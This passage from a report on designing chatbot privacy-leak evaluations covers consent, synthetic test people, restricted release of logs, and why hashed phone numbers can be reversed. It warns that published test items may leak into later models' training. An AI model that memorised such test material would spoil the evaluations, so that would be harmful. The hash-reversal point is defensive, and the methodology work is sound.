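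#### Consenting subjects

Volunteers who let an evaluator test their details need to know who will receive them. LMP2 doesn't keep participants' full answers after the session, but the model's provider receives their names and two-character cues, which participants explicitly consented to. Consent to a test wouldn't automatically cover publication or a later test by another team.

A participant can't consent on behalf of other people mentioned in a chatbot's answers. She can agree to a question about her brother's name, for example, but not to the publication of his name. If the chatbot produces a stranger's phone number, the evaluator has data about someone who never joined the study. The consent form should therefore explain how the evaluator will handle other people's details, and the public report should leave them out.

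Volunteers who choose their own questions may avoid sensitive details, as LMP2's users did. An evaluator who wants to measure phone-number leaks should therefore recruit people who agree to that test in advance, although they may differ from people who refuse.

#### Synthetic people

An evaluator can publish a complete test about fictional people, including the prompts, correct answers and chatbot replies, so that other researchers can repeat it exactly. This works well for testing whether a chatbot leaks planted details and for measuring what it invents about people who don't exist.

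The published test can't measure how often a commercial chatbot leaks real people's details from its training data. Later models may also be trained on the test, and its fictional people would then no longer work as unseen controls. An evaluator can reduce this problem by publishing the program that creates the names but using a new, secret set of names for each test.

Invented contact details also need care, because a random phone number may belong to someone. Some countries reserve phone numbers for fiction, such as 555-0100 to 555-0199 in the US, and the domain example.com is reserved for examples. But a model may recognise these as harmless and disclose them more readily than realistic details. To check whether this affects the results, the evaluator could test a small set of realistic numbers that the research team controls.

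#### Restricted release

For tests that need real people, the evaluator can publish the method and keep the personal details private. The public release could contain the scoring code, the types of attack, the number of attempts and the results. Staufer and Morehouse, for example, released their tool's code under a non-commercial licence. Approved reviewers could inspect, but not copy, the complete logs on a secure computer and check a sample of the scores.

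Giving only selected reviewers access to the logs is less open than releasing a public data set, and outsiders may doubt the reviewers' independence if the developer selects them all. An institution independent of the developer could hold the logs and decide who gets access. It could also run the same test on a new model and publish only the totals.

Tests that developers build from customer conversations need similar protection. OpenAI forecast GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour using only conversations from people who had allowed the company to use their data to improve its models. That permission doesn't make their messages suitable for publication. Removing names may not be enough, since models can identify people from other clues, as Wen and Li showed with anonymised interviews.

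Replacing phone numbers with hashes is not a safe way to hide them. A hash is a fixed code that a computer calculates from data. There are only ten billion possible ten-digit numbers, so an attacker can hash every one and look for a match. A modern graphics card can do this within seconds if the hash is fast to compute.

Before the test, the evaluator can add a long random secret to the complete file of targets and correct answers, then publish the file's hash. Approved reviewers who later receive the file and the secret can confirm that nobody changed the targets or answers after seeing the results. Outsiders without the secret can't use the hash to check guesses about who was in the test.
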